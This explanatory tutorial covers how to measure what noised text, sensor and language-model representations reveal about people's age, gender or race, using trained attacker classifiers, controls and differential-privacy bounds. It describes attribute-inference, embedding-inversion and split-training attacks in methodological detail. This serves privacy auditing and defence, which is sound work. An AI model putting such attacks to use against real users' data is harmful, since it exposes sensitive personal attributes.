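# Measuring Privacy Leakage from Noised Representations with Trained Attackers, and How the Results Compare with Analytic Bounds

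## What does it mean to measure leakage by training an attacker?

Many computer systems turn a person's text, voice or picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass the vector on in place of the original. The numbers mean nothing to a human reader but can still reveal facts about the person, such as gender, age or ethnicity. A common precaution is to add random noise to the vector before releasing it. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines this precaution for text. There are two ways to assess how much the noisy vector still reveals. One is to train a model to guess a fact about the person from the vector and count how often it succeeds. The other is to prove, from the kind and amount of noise, a limit on how often any guesser can succeed.

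### The setting

Suppose someone writes a review of a shop on a phone, and the review site's server needs to work out only whether the review is favourable. To avoid sending the text, the phone runs a neural network, the *encoder*, which turns the review X into a vector f(X), the *code* (also called a representation, latent code or embedding). The phone then adds random noise N and sends the *released vector*, Z = f(X) + N, from which the server predicts the sentiment. An eavesdropper intercepts Z and wants to learn the reviewer's age group, the *sensitive attribute* S. The analysis is the same if the eavesdropper is an employee of the site or a thief who copies the stored vectors a year later.

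Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, studied almost this case, but without the noise. They point out that age can get into the code in two ways. If older reviewers tend to give better ratings, age helps to predict sentiment, so training preserves it and removing it lowers accuracy. But the code may also contain age when age is unrelated to sentiment, because people of different ages write differently and training does nothing to remove the difference.

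The eavesdropper here is passive. In *Bayes Security*, Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020) model this as a game: a secret is drawn at random, the system produces an output from it, and the adversary sees the output and makes one guess. Cryptographers would consider this adversary weak, since theirs can usually choose the inputs, but it fits the many privacy problems in which an outsider can only watch. The eavesdropper must still learn how age shows up in a released vector. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) stresses that such learning requires vectors matched to people whose attribute the attacker knows. In the running case, anyone with a copy of the app can easily get these by feeding it reviews by authors of known age and collecting the resulting vectors.

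### Scoring a guess

Suppose 60% of the reviewers are under 35 and 40% are over 45. An eavesdropper who never sees a vector can answer "under 35" every time and be right 60% of the time. This is the *baseline guess*, and its accuracy is the share of the most common group, max P(S = s). An attacker's raw success rate means little until we subtract the baseline accuracy. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a secret that is true of one person in ten, where a guesser who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without learning anything.

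The *Bayes-optimal attacker* is at the other extreme. It is an idealised guesser that knows the exact probability of each age group given each possible vector and always picks the more likely one. Its average accuracy is E[max P(S = s | Z)], and no other attacker can do better on average. The corresponding error rate is the Bayes risk, which *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) treats as the quantity a leakage measurement should estimate.

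In a simplified example, suppose the released vector takes only two values, z₁ and z₂. Reviewers under 35 produce z₁ 70% of the time, and reviewers over 45 produce it 20% of the time. Out of 100 reviewers, 42 are young with z₁, 8 are old with z₁, 18 are young with z₂ and 32 are old with z₂. The best rule is to guess "under 35" on z₁ and "over 45" on z₂, which is right for 74 reviewers. Always guessing "under 35" is right for 60, so the *advantage* over this baseline is 14 percentage points.

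Not all researchers compute advantage this way. For an attribute with two values, Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, define it as how often the best possible attacker gives an answer when it is true, minus how often it gives that answer when it is false. On this scale, 0 is random guessing and 1 is complete inference. The toy system scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, compared with 14 points under the previous definition.

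Accuracy above the baseline guess is easy to explain, but it can miss small leaks altogether when one group is larger than the other. If young reviewers in the toy example instead produced z₁ 60% of the time and old ones 50%, "under 35" would be the better answer whichever vector arrived, so even the Bayes-optimal attacker would gain nothing over the baseline guess. The vector would still shift the odds a little, and Zhang and colleagues' measure would capture this leak, with a value of 0.1.

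### Attribute inference and its neighbours

*Attribute inference* is guessing one fact about a person from a vector. It is often discussed with two other attacks on vectors, and Song and Raghunathan (2020) tested all three on text embeddings in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*. *Reconstruction*, or inversion, is trying to recover the input itself; their attacks recovered between 50% and 70% of the words in a sentence. *Membership inference* is determining whether a given text was in the encoder's training data. A vector can completely reveal a reviewer's age even if the review was not in that data.

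Reconstruction has since become much more exact. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions word for word from the vectors of text-embedding-3-small, a commercial embedding model. An attacker who recovers the text also learns any attribute that the text makes plain. But a failed reconstruction is poor evidence that an attribute is safe, because noise that scrambles every word may leave enough of the style to reveal the author's age. One therefore has to test the attribute directly. *DP-Forward* (2023) does this by training a three-layer network to infer a film's genre, which stands in for a sensitive attribute, from the noised embedding of a review.

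The term "attribute inference" has an older use that can cause confusion. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces this use to work on warfarin, a blood thinner, in which the attacker combined a model's recommended dose with background facts about the patient to infer a genetic marker. Such studies typically assume the attacker already knows everything about the person except one attribute, whereas the eavesdropper in the running case knows only Z.

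Measured leakage also depends on which vector the attacker gets. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise hospital notes, then tried to infer the patient's recorded race from vectors that such a system might store. They used five groups of equal size, so the baseline guess is right 20% of the time. After they trained the model to hide race in one vector, the internal state at the last word of the prompt, a fresh attacker using that vector was right 20.3% of the time. An attacker using another vector from the same model, the average over all the words, was still right about 32% of the time. The test on the protected vector was sound, but it would have been wrong to claim that the system as a whole did not leak race.

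### Two ways of proving a limit

*Local differential privacy* is a guarantee that any two inputs produce any given released vector with nearly the same probability. For all inputs x and x′ and every set T of possible vectors, P(Z ∈ T | x) ≤ e^ε · P(Z ∈ T | x′) + δ. A small ε keeps the two probabilities close, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding the ratio. *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013), which uses δ = 0, describes the result as plausible deniability, since any vector received is nearly as likely to have come from some other input. The classic example is Warner's randomised response for surveys on embarrassing subjects. If each person tells the truth with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise, a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1. "Local" means that people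 add the noise themselves before sending anything; in the central model, as NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains, a trusted curator holds the raw data and adds noise to the published results. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) describes the central guarantee as a limit on how much one person's presence in a dataset can change a result. The phone's guarantee is harder to meet because it must cover every pair of reviews, however different. The noise therefore has to grow with the *sensitivity*, the greatest distance between the codes of any two inputs, but the guarantee then covers every attribute, including ones that nobody thought to test.

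*Mutual information* is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For the age group and the released vector it is I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z), the uncertainty about age group before seeing the vector minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the first toy example the uncertainty falls from 0.97 bits to 0.79, so the vector reveals about 0.18 bits. Mutual information is zero only when the vector and age group are independent, so it is above zero in the second toy example, where accuracy missed a small leak. Because it is an average, it can be low even when a few people are badly exposed. It also depends on the population, so the same encoder and noise can give a different figure for reviewers in another country. Coavoux and colleagues call it the obvious measure for their purpose but do not use it because it is hard to compute for continuous vectors.

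### Why attacks and bounds point in opposite directions

A successful attack proves that at least so much leaks. A valid bound proves that at most so much can. For expected accuracy the two fit into one line:

accuracy of any actual attacker ≤ accuracy of the Bayes-optimal attacker ≤ any valid limit

We want to know how accurate the best possible attacker would be, but in most real systems nobody can calculate this. If a trained attacker guesses age correctly 66% of the time and a proof shows that no attacker can exceed 90%, the best possible attacker's accuracy could be anywhere between those figures. Training a more accurate attacker or proving a tighter bound would narrow the range.

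Each kind of evidence therefore bounds leakage from only one side. An attacker may do no better than the baseline guess because there is nothing to find or because the attacker is poor. Likewise, a limit of 90% doesn't show whether any attacker can get near 90%. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) prove that a trained attacker gives a lower bound on mutual information. The bound is the uncertainty about the attribute minus the attacker's average log loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the true answer. It never exceeds the true mutual information, and it falls short by exactly as much as the attacker's probabilities diverge from the correct ones.

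They also show how much a failed attack can understate leakage. In one experiment, they altered face-recognition vectors to hide gender, training the alteration to fool a classifier called an *in-training adversary*. By the end, that classifier's accuracy was no more than 51.8%, where chance is 50%. A new classifier, trained after the alteration was fixed, reached at least 62.2% on the same models.

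A successful attack proves leakage only if it works on people the attacker has not trained on, and on enough of them to rule out luck. The analytic bound is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold in the running software, with noise of the stated size and codes no further apart than the proof assumes. A *privacy audit* converts an attack's success into a statistical lower bound on the true ε. If that lower bound is above the ε that the designers claimed, the claim is false at the stated level of confidence, as *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains. Auditors call an audit tight when its estimate is close to the theoretical figure. Audits of complex systems are often not tight, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025).

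### The 2018 experiment

Coavoux and colleagues made a new classifier's success on hidden text representations their measure of privacy. They first trained a network to predict the sentiment of reviews from the site Trustpilot. They then froze it, ran reviews through it and paired each resulting code with the author's self-reported gender and age group. Finally they trained a separate small network on those pairs and tested it on reviews it had not seen. The age results, for the best attacker across the encoders they tried, are these:

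| Reviews from | Baseline guess | Attacker reading the code | Classifier trained on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 58.4% | 63.4% | 78.0% |
| France | 50.1% | 60.6% | 63.4% |
| Germany | 50.9% | 58.6% | 75.2% |
| United Kingdom | 56.7% | 61.8% | 76.3% |
| United States | 63.7% | 63.9% | 74.8% |

In four countries the code clearly revealed something about age, although the network had been trained only to predict sentiment. The American gap of 0.2 points amounts to about six of the 2,767 test reviews, which is well within chance. For gender, the attacker stayed within about one point of the baseline guess in all five countries, but it beat the baseline by 14 points on a separate set of blog posts, sorted by topic.

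The last column comes from a network that learns its own representation of the text to predict age. Coavoux and colleagues call it an upper bound, but it is one trained model's score, and a stronger model could exceed it. The gap between the last two columns is also hard to interpret. In the American reviews, age was recoverable from the text at 74.8%, but from the code at barely above the baseline guess. The encoder may have discarded the information about age, or a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units may have been unable to find it.

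They suggest that if an attacker does about as well as the baseline guess, it is reasonable to think the code reveals little. But they add that a single attacker's performance is not sufficient evidence of robustness, and that a code should withstand any type of attack. They tried only one type, though they trained that attacker from scratch after fixing the encoder. They criticise earlier work by Li, Baldwin and Cohn for using the same adversary both to train the encoder and to judge it, which risks overestimating privacy.

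## How is the attacker trained, tested and scored?

Before training an attacker on noised vectors, the evaluator, who stands in for the eavesdropper, should fix the encoder's weights and the noise level at the values the system will use. Coavoux and colleagues likewise froze their encoder before they trained an attacker on its codes. If the designers later retrain the encoder or lower the noise, the system is different and the evaluator has to repeat the test.

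### The procedure

The evaluator next collects reviews by authors of known age, runs each one through the encoder and adds freshly drawn noise each time. Each training review should get many noisy copies, so that the attacker can learn which differences between vectors are only noise. An eavesdropper with the app can make such copies too. Each test review gets one copy, because the real system releases one vector per review.

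The records are then split into a training set, a tuning set and a test set, with all of one person's reviews in the same set. Otherwise the attacker could learn a prolific reviewer's style and age in training and recognise that person in the test set, and the score would overstate how much the vector reveals about people the attacker wasn't trained on. One can check for this by giving each person a random age and retraining the attacker. If it predicts the random ages in the test set better than the baseline guess does, it must be recognising people. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced this kind of check for word vectors, giving each word a random label so that a classifier could succeed only by memorising words.

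Training adjusts the attacker to minimise its average log loss, or *cross-entropy*, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the attacker gave to the person's true age group. The tuning set decides the settings, including when to stop. Stopping too early makes any system look safe, as Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, show without setting out to. They studied a lending model in which several institutions send codes about the same applicants to a central server, and they trained attackers on the frozen codes, without noise, to tell whether an applicant was under 25. On a balanced test set, where the baseline guess is right half the time, the results for their own method and one rival were these:

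| Passes through the training data | Rival method | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| 20 | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 40 | 59.8% | 56.2% |
| 80 | 62.3% | 57.9% |

After 20 passes, the two methods look equally private and neither seems to leak much. The difference appears only with longer training, and both columns are still rising at the end, so even the last row probably understates what this attacker could learn. (The attacker's architecture matters as well as its training time.)

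The evaluator should use the test set only once, after making every choice, because picking the best of many versions of the attacker by their test scores favours the lucky ones. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, attacked a language model whose training was divided between a data owner and a cloud server. In one experiment they chose the best of 50 training passes by its score on the test data, so they treat that score as evidence that the attacker works, not as an estimate of leakage.

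The network starts from random weights, so the evaluator also repeats training with different random seeds. Wasif and colleagues used 30, and the success rates at 80 passes had standard deviations of about 4 to 6 points. A single run could easily have reversed the ranking in the table. If we treat the seeds as independent, the final gap of 4.4 points has a margin of error of about ±2.7 points. That margin is probably too narrow, because every run used the same thousand or so applicants. An average over seeds can also understate the threat, because a real attacker may train 30 models and keep the one that does best on the tuning set. It is sensible to report that model's test score too.

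Finally, the evaluator reports an interval. For an accuracy p measured on n independent people, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the attacker is 60% accurate on 1,000 people, half from each age group, the margin of error is about 3 points. Its true accuracy is then plausibly between 57% and 63%, which is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. An accuracy of 51% would not be clearly better than guessing, and reducing the margin to one point would take nearly 10,000 people. A thousand reviews by a hundred people are not a thousand independent tests, so researchers usually compute the interval by resampling people and keeping each person's reviews together.

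### Accuracy and its alternatives

When the groups differ in size, accuracy can rank a capable attacker below a baseline that always guesses the larger group. If 90% of reviewers are under 35, an attacker that is right about 80% of the people in each age group has 80% accuracy, while the baseline has 90%.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the success rates in each group. The constant guess scores 50% and the attacker 80%. With two groups, the advantage as Zhang and colleagues define it is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, here 0.6. An attacker trained on the raw mixture learns to favour the larger group, so to suit this score the evaluator should weight the groups equally in training or lower the probability threshold for answering "over 45".

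The *AUC*, or area under the curve, does not require a threshold. It is the chance that the attacker gives a randomly chosen older reviewer a higher probability of being over 45 than it gives a randomly chosen younger one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker ranks people no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks every older reviewer above every younger one.

The two toy systems described earlier, the first with a large leak and the second with one too small to change the best guess, show how the scores differ. The best possible attacker for each score would get:

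| Score | No leakage | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 74% | 60% |
| Accuracy above the baseline guess | 0 | 14 points | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.18 bits | 0.007 bits |

Balanced accuracy and AUC both detect the small leak that accuracy misses. They don't depend on group sizes, so they are suitable for comparing systems, but they don't show how likely a particular guess is to be right. For example, if only 10% of reviewers are over 45, the attacker that is right about 80% of each group labels 26 out of 100 reviewers "over 45", and only 8 of those 26 are.

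Averages can also hide a few people who are badly exposed. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, describe an attack on Netflix ratings that identified only 2 of 50 targets with high confidence. Averaged over all 50, such an attack might look harmless. They therefore let the attacker decline to guess, and measure both how often its guesses are right (precision) and how many people it guesses about (recall). In over a quarter of their attacks on moderately anonymised tables of personal data, this measure showed a risk where the older kind, based on accuracy alone, showed none.

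### What the baseline has to include

So far the baseline guess has used only the sizes of the groups, but an eavesdropper often knows more. Francis and Wagner give the example of an attack that infers people's sex from an anonymised table of professions and is right 98% of the time. If the targets are construction workers and 98% of construction workers are men, the table has added nothing, although the attack would look like a serious breach against a baseline of 50%.

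Researchers have made this mistake. In the warfarin study, the attack on patients in the model's training data beat a guess based on overall frequencies by 22%. According to Francis and Wagner, the margin fell to 3% when the attack was compared with the same attack on patients the model had never seen, so most of the apparent leak came from general medical knowledge. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) reports a similar result for census and hospital data. Three published attacks on trained models did worse than filling in the missing attribute from the known ones without using the model. In three of four settings, they also did worse than always guessing the most common value.

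Those attacks targeted models and tables built from many people's data, whereas the vector in the running case comes from the person's own review. The attacker's accuracy should be compared with what the eavesdropper could achieve without the vector. Suppose the eavesdropper knows that the review is of a student bar, where 90% of reviewers are under 35. An attacker that reaches 91% accuracy has gained only one percentage point from the vector, even though it is 31 points above the site-wide baseline of 60%. To measure the gain, the evaluator trains one model on the known facts alone and another on the known facts plus the vector, then tests both on the same people.

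The first of these models, the baseline, needs to be trained as carefully as the second. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) did the corresponding calculation for word vectors, to measure how much a vector reveals about grammar beyond what the word itself reveals. The true gain can't be negative, but the estimate is the difference between two imperfect models' losses, so it can be too high or too low. A poorly trained baseline makes the vector look more revealing than it is.

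### What the attacker's loss measures

The lower bound on mutual information that Öztürk and colleagues prove follows from the definition of cross-entropy in a few steps. Write p(s | z) for the true probability of age group s given vector z, and q(s | z) for the attacker's estimate. The attacker's cross-entropy, in bits, is

CE = −E[log₂ q(S | Z)]

Multiplying and dividing by the true probability inside the logarithm splits it into two parts:

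CE = −E[log₂ p(S | Z)] + E[log₂ (p(S | Z) / q(S | Z))]

The first part is H(S | Z), the remaining uncertainty about age. The second is the average *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the true probabilities to the attacker's, a measure of how wrong the attacker's probabilities are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are exactly right. Since I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z), it follows that

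I(S; Z) = H(S) − CE + average KL divergence ≥ H(S) − CE

Pimentel and colleagues give this derivation for linguistic labels, and *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021) uses the same inequality for sensitive attributes. Because this is only a lower bound, a result near zero doesn't rule out a large leak. The same is true of the neural estimators of mutual information that rest on similar inequalities.

The first toy system shows how the bound can fail to be useful. An attacker with the exact probabilities (84% "under 35" on z₁, 64% "over 45" on z₂) gets a bound of 0.18 bits, which is the full leakage. An overconfident attacker that makes the same guesses but assigns them 95% and 90% still has the best possible accuracy, 74%. However, its confident mistakes raise its cross-entropy to 1.02 bits, above the initial uncertainty of 0.97 bits. The resulting bound of −0.05 bits is valid but uninformative,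 because leakage can't be negative. The evaluator should therefore correct the attacker's confidence on the tuning set before computing the bound.

The inequality concerns expected loss, so the evaluator has to estimate that loss on people outside the training set and give an interval. An attacker that has memorised its training records has almost no loss on them, so using that figure would make nearly any system appear to leak everything. If the test set has two equal groups, H(S) is 1 bit and the bound applies to an equally mixed population, but the site's real reviewers may be mixed differently.

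Cross-entropy is also the basis of the *minimum description length*, a score that takes into account how hard the leak is to learn. Suppose Alice has the reviewers' vectors and ages, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the ages in as few bits as possible. In the method that Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, call the online code, she sends the first small block of ages at full cost, one bit each for two groups. Both of them train the same attacker on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. For K groups and blocks ending at records t₁, t₂, …, t_m, the total is

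L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ qᵢ(ages in block i + 1 | vectors in block i + 1)

where the attacker qᵢ has trained on the first tᵢ records. A leak that a few examples expose gives a short total. One that takes many examples to learn gives a longer total, even if the final accuracy is the same.

Voita and Titov tested this on vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model. Using vectors from the lowest layer, a classifier predicted parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy and random labels attached to words with 96.3%, so by accuracy alone the random labels looked easier to predict. The description length was 173 kilobits for parts of speech and 302 for the random labels, which correctly ranks the random labels as harder. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) applied the online code to representations after its method had tried to remove demographic information from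 them. A long description means that an attacker needs more labelled examples, which gives some protection against a casual eavesdropper but little against one who can collect thousands of reviews.

### Can this attacker find a leak at all?

If the attacker does no better than the baseline guess, the evaluator needs a *positive control* before crediting the noise. This is the same kind of attacker, trained in the same way on unprotected vectors. If it also fails, the failure on the noised vectors is not evidence that the noise works.

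Politis and Pappas ran such a control in their decoy study, where the attacker tried to identify the word behind each vector. The upper end of its accuracy interval was 24 points above the baseline guess on unprotected vectors and 0.3 points above it on protected ones. But the same attacker found almost nothing in unprotected vectors from another configuration of the system, so a control on one kind of vector does not show that the attacker works on another.

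They also planted artificial leaks of known size. Their main score was 0.35 points above baseline when the leak affected either 2% or 4% of the data, about 1 point above at 6%, and over 4 points above at 10%. This kind of test shows the smallest leak the attacker can detect, whereas a control on unprotected vectors shows only that it can detect a large one.

A *shuffled-label control* guards against the opposite error, finding a leak that isn't there. The evaluator assigns the ages to the vectors at random, retrains the attacker and scores it in the usual way. A score clearly above the baseline then points to a fault in the test. In the nine main runs of the decoy study, the attacker beat the baseline by 0.65 to 1.50 points with real labels and stayed within 0.08 points of it with shuffled ones. This difference makes the very small effect with real labels believable. The result of a single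 shuffle can vary by chance, so *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies what language models encode internally, used ten shuffles over three model seeds.

The evaluator can also shuffle labels only within groups that share something the eavesdropper already knows. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether a model's internal vectors predict its success on a question. Success rates varied with the vector's position in the reasoning, so a classifier could have scored well by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among vectors at the same position. Classifiers trained on the real labels still beat the control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another. In the running case, the evaluator would shuffle ages among reviews of the same shop. If the attacker did as well with shuffled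 ages as with real ones, it would be recognising the shop.

### When the test itself is at fault

In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (November 2026), Politis and Pappas re-examine four sets of experiments from their own research programme with such controls in mind. The experiments concern split training, in which a client runs the first layers of a language model on private text, a server runs later layers, and the two exchange vectors and training corrections. Politis and Pappas chose the cases after seeing the results, so the counts do not show how common these faults are elsewhere.

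One set of experiments compared 19 configurations of a split system and needed 24 attackers, or probes, to cover three kinds of secret, four channels and two families of defence. Only 4 of the 24 passed calibration, and all four recovered pieces of the input text from the training corrections. Without the other 20, no configuration could be judged "private". The four working probes found leaks in 13 configurations, and those findings remain valid because they don't depend on the other probes. Whether the other six configurations were private remained undetermined.

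Another set contained an indexing error. The software matched the vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) with the label for the next token, so the attacker was scored on predicting the next token instead of recovering the current one. This invalidated the claim that the system resisted recovery of the current token. The positive control used the same shifted labels but still scored well, because a token's vector helps to predict the next token. The control would have failed if the labels in neighbouring rows had been unrelated, such as the ages of different reviewers. Checking a few vectors against their labels by hand is therefore worthwhile, even after the controls have passed.

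Politis and Pappas sort claims into five kinds. A *breach* is a leak found by a calibrated probe, and a *non-detection* is a calibrated probe's failure to find one. A claim is *undetermined* if the necessary controls were missing or failed, *invalid* if the test measured something else, and *out of scope* if it extends a result to an attacker or system that nobody tested. Non-detection and undetermined are the easiest to confuse when a paper reports only accuracy, because an attacker's score of 50% on a balanced test set could fall under either.

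### What an evaluator should record

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, turn these lessons into a framework for testing split and distributed language models. It asks evaluators to record eight things, which carry over to the review site as follows:

| What to record | In the running case |
|---|---|
| Target | The version of the encoder and the noise level |
| Attacker's position | An eavesdropper who can read messages but not alter them |
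| Observations | One released vector per review |
| Knowledge | A copy of the app, and perhaps the name of the shop |
| Budget | The number of labelled reviews, training time and tuning attempts |
| Data | Who the reviewers are and how the evaluator divided them |
| Measure | For example, balanced accuracy on age group |
| Controls and decision rule | Unprotected vectors, shuffled ages, the method for the interval and the threshold for a pass |

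Changing only the kind of data attacked can change the result substantially. The same attack on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, recovered about 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia text and every token in artificial clinical notes written from templates. The accuracy of the baseline guess also varied, from under 3% on Wikipedia to 20% on code, so each kind of data needs its own baseline.

Under the suite's scoring rule, a defence passes only if it has at least three runs with different seeds, the strongest attack scores no more than one percentage point above the baseline, and a linked control test without the defence shows that this type of attack can succeed. If the control is missing, the verdict is "insufficient evidence". The rule uses the upper end of each attack's interval, which makes small tests hard to pass. With 768 scored tokens, an attack that did no better than the baseline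 would still score 2 to 4 points above it. The control is also scored by the upper end of its interval, so a wide enough interval could qualify an attack that recovered almost nothing. Politis and Pappas advise checking the control's actual recovery rate before relying on it.

The suite also saves each attack's individual predictions, so others can compute a different score without repeating the experiment. It lists the applicable attacks that nobody ran.

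## How much does the attacker's architecture change the result?

A careful evaluation can still understate a leak if it uses the wrong kind of attacker. The most convenient choice is the adversary used to train the encoder, since it already exists when training ends. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether that adversary's score is a reliable measure of leakage.

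"Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data" (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes training an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary with one hidden layer tried to tell from the encoder's output whether the author was Black or white. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and wording, and the two groups were the same size, so guessing would be right half the time. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which looks like complete removal of the race information. The encoder was then frozen, and a new attacker with the same architecture was trained on the same data. It reached 56.0% on about 10,000 development tweets, with a margin of error of about one point. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

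The adversarial training had helped, because an attacker reached 64.5% accuracy on codes from an encoder trained without it. The benefit was smaller for other attributes. On a separate set of tweets, a new attacker guessed gender with 58.5% accuracy after adversarial training and 60.1% without it, although the adversary used during training was close to 50%.

The information was present even in the codes of the training tweets. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of these tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%, and the attackers still reached between 58% and 64%. They were checking for overfitting, where the encoder and adversary might have removed the information perfectly from the training tweets but not from others.

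A better explanation is that the encoder learns to lower the accuracy of one adversary that is still training, which is easier than removing the information. Each training step updates the adversary to predict race better and the encoder to make that adversary predict worse. Suppose one coordinate of the code is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the adversary has learned this rule. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong every time, yet the coordinate reveals exactly as much as before. Once the adversary has relearned the rule, the encoder can swap the signs again or move the information to another coordinate, so the adversary's accuracy can hover around 50% throughout training. A new attacker can learn the rule more easily because the encoder no longer changes.

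By the cross-entropy identity, the encoder can raise the adversary's loss either by removing information or by making the adversary's probabilities less accurate. Öztürk and colleagues try to prevent the second by also training their adversary on vectors stored from earlier steps, so that it doesn't forget directions the encoder used earlier.

Elazar and Goldberg also tried stronger adversaries, enlarging the hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 while keeping the later attacker at 300. For race, the attacker's accuracy rose with every larger adversary, to between 56.2% and 58.1%. For gender, the largest adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units reduced it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, slightly above the result with no adversary. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the race result to 54.8%, but with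 ten the encoder could not learn its main task. No setting worked best for all three attributes, and none removed the leak completely.

### The same test on newer protections

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, repeated this comparison on six adversarially trained protections. The data were motion-sensor recordings of 24 people, and the protections altered each recording to hide the person's gender and identity while keeping the activity recognisable. The attacker passed recordings of known people through the finished protection, collected the results and trained a new classifier on them. The ranges below cover the six methods, each averaged over three seeds:

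| Attribute | Baseline guess | In-training adversary | New attacker | New attacker, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 57.0% | 56.9–64.5% | 79.9–83.9% | 98.0% |
| Identity | 5.3% | 4.7–11.7% | 31.9–48.4% | 91.7% |

The gap is much larger than in the tweets. Testing an attacker on identity requires the same people to appear in the training and test sets, so some of the gender result may come from recognising individuals. The gender result would probably be lower for people who weren't in the training set. Even so, the in-training adversary was a poor measure of leakage, because it missed the identity leak as well.

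Chen and colleagues' own method, PASS, avoids adversarial training. It replaces each recording with one drawn at random from a pool of 4,096, using probabilities learned by a network. Against PASS, the new attacker's accuracy on gender was 57.0% for every seed, exactly the same as the baseline guess. The attacker had probably learned to give the more common answer every time, so balanced accuracy or AUC would be a better check. Because the pool is finite, an attacker could also count how often each replacement stands in for a man or a woman, without using a network.

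### What a linear probe misses

A *linear probe* multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It is quick to train and needs relatively few labelled vectors, but it can miss an attribute that depends on how coordinates interact.

Suppose two coordinates of the code are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The signs match for reviewers under 35 and differ for reviewers over 45. Age group is then the *exclusive-or* of the coordinates, so neither coordinate alone reveals anything about it. Both groups also have the same average vector, (0, 0). The linear probe with the lowest expected log loss assigns everyone a probability of one half, so its accuracy is 50%.

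A network with one hidden layer can solve the problem. It needs to compute

|z₁ + z₂| − |z₁ − z₂|

which is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. Each absolute value takes two hidden units of the common kind that output max(0, input), so four units are enough. With independent Gaussian noise of equal size on both coordinates, this rule is also the Bayes-optimal attacker. If p is the chance that noise leaves the sign of one coordinate unchanged, its accuracy is p² + (1 − p)², because two wrong signs cancel out.

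| Standard deviation of the noise | Linear probe | Two-layer network | If one coordinate held the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 73.3% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 57.3% | 69.1% |

The last two columns show that noise hides the exclusive-or faster than it hides a single coordinate. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, the advantage is 2p − 1 for one coordinate and (2p − 1)² for the exclusive-or. Noise therefore offers some protection against nonlinear leaks, but a linear probe can still miss nearly all of the leakage at moderate noise levels.

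The attacker's architecture matters most when the protection is linear. LEACE, a widely used method for erasing an attribute from a code, makes the groups' average vectors equal while changing the code as little as possible. A linear probe at 50% accuracy after LEACE therefore mostly confirms that the method worked as designed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages do not make the code independent of the attribute, so it uses nonlinear attackers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes the same criticism of linear erasure in general.

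Even the linear result depends on the metric. Suppose some weighted sum equals 1 for nine in ten older reviewers, −9 for the tenth, and 0 for every younger reviewer. Both groups average 0, so a probe trained on that sum with log loss learns nothing, but ranking people by the sum gives an AUC of 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns about this difference between AUC and log loss. In the exclusive-or example, a line drawn by hand to cut off one of the four corners would be right 75% of the time without noise, but training with log loss doesn't produce that line.

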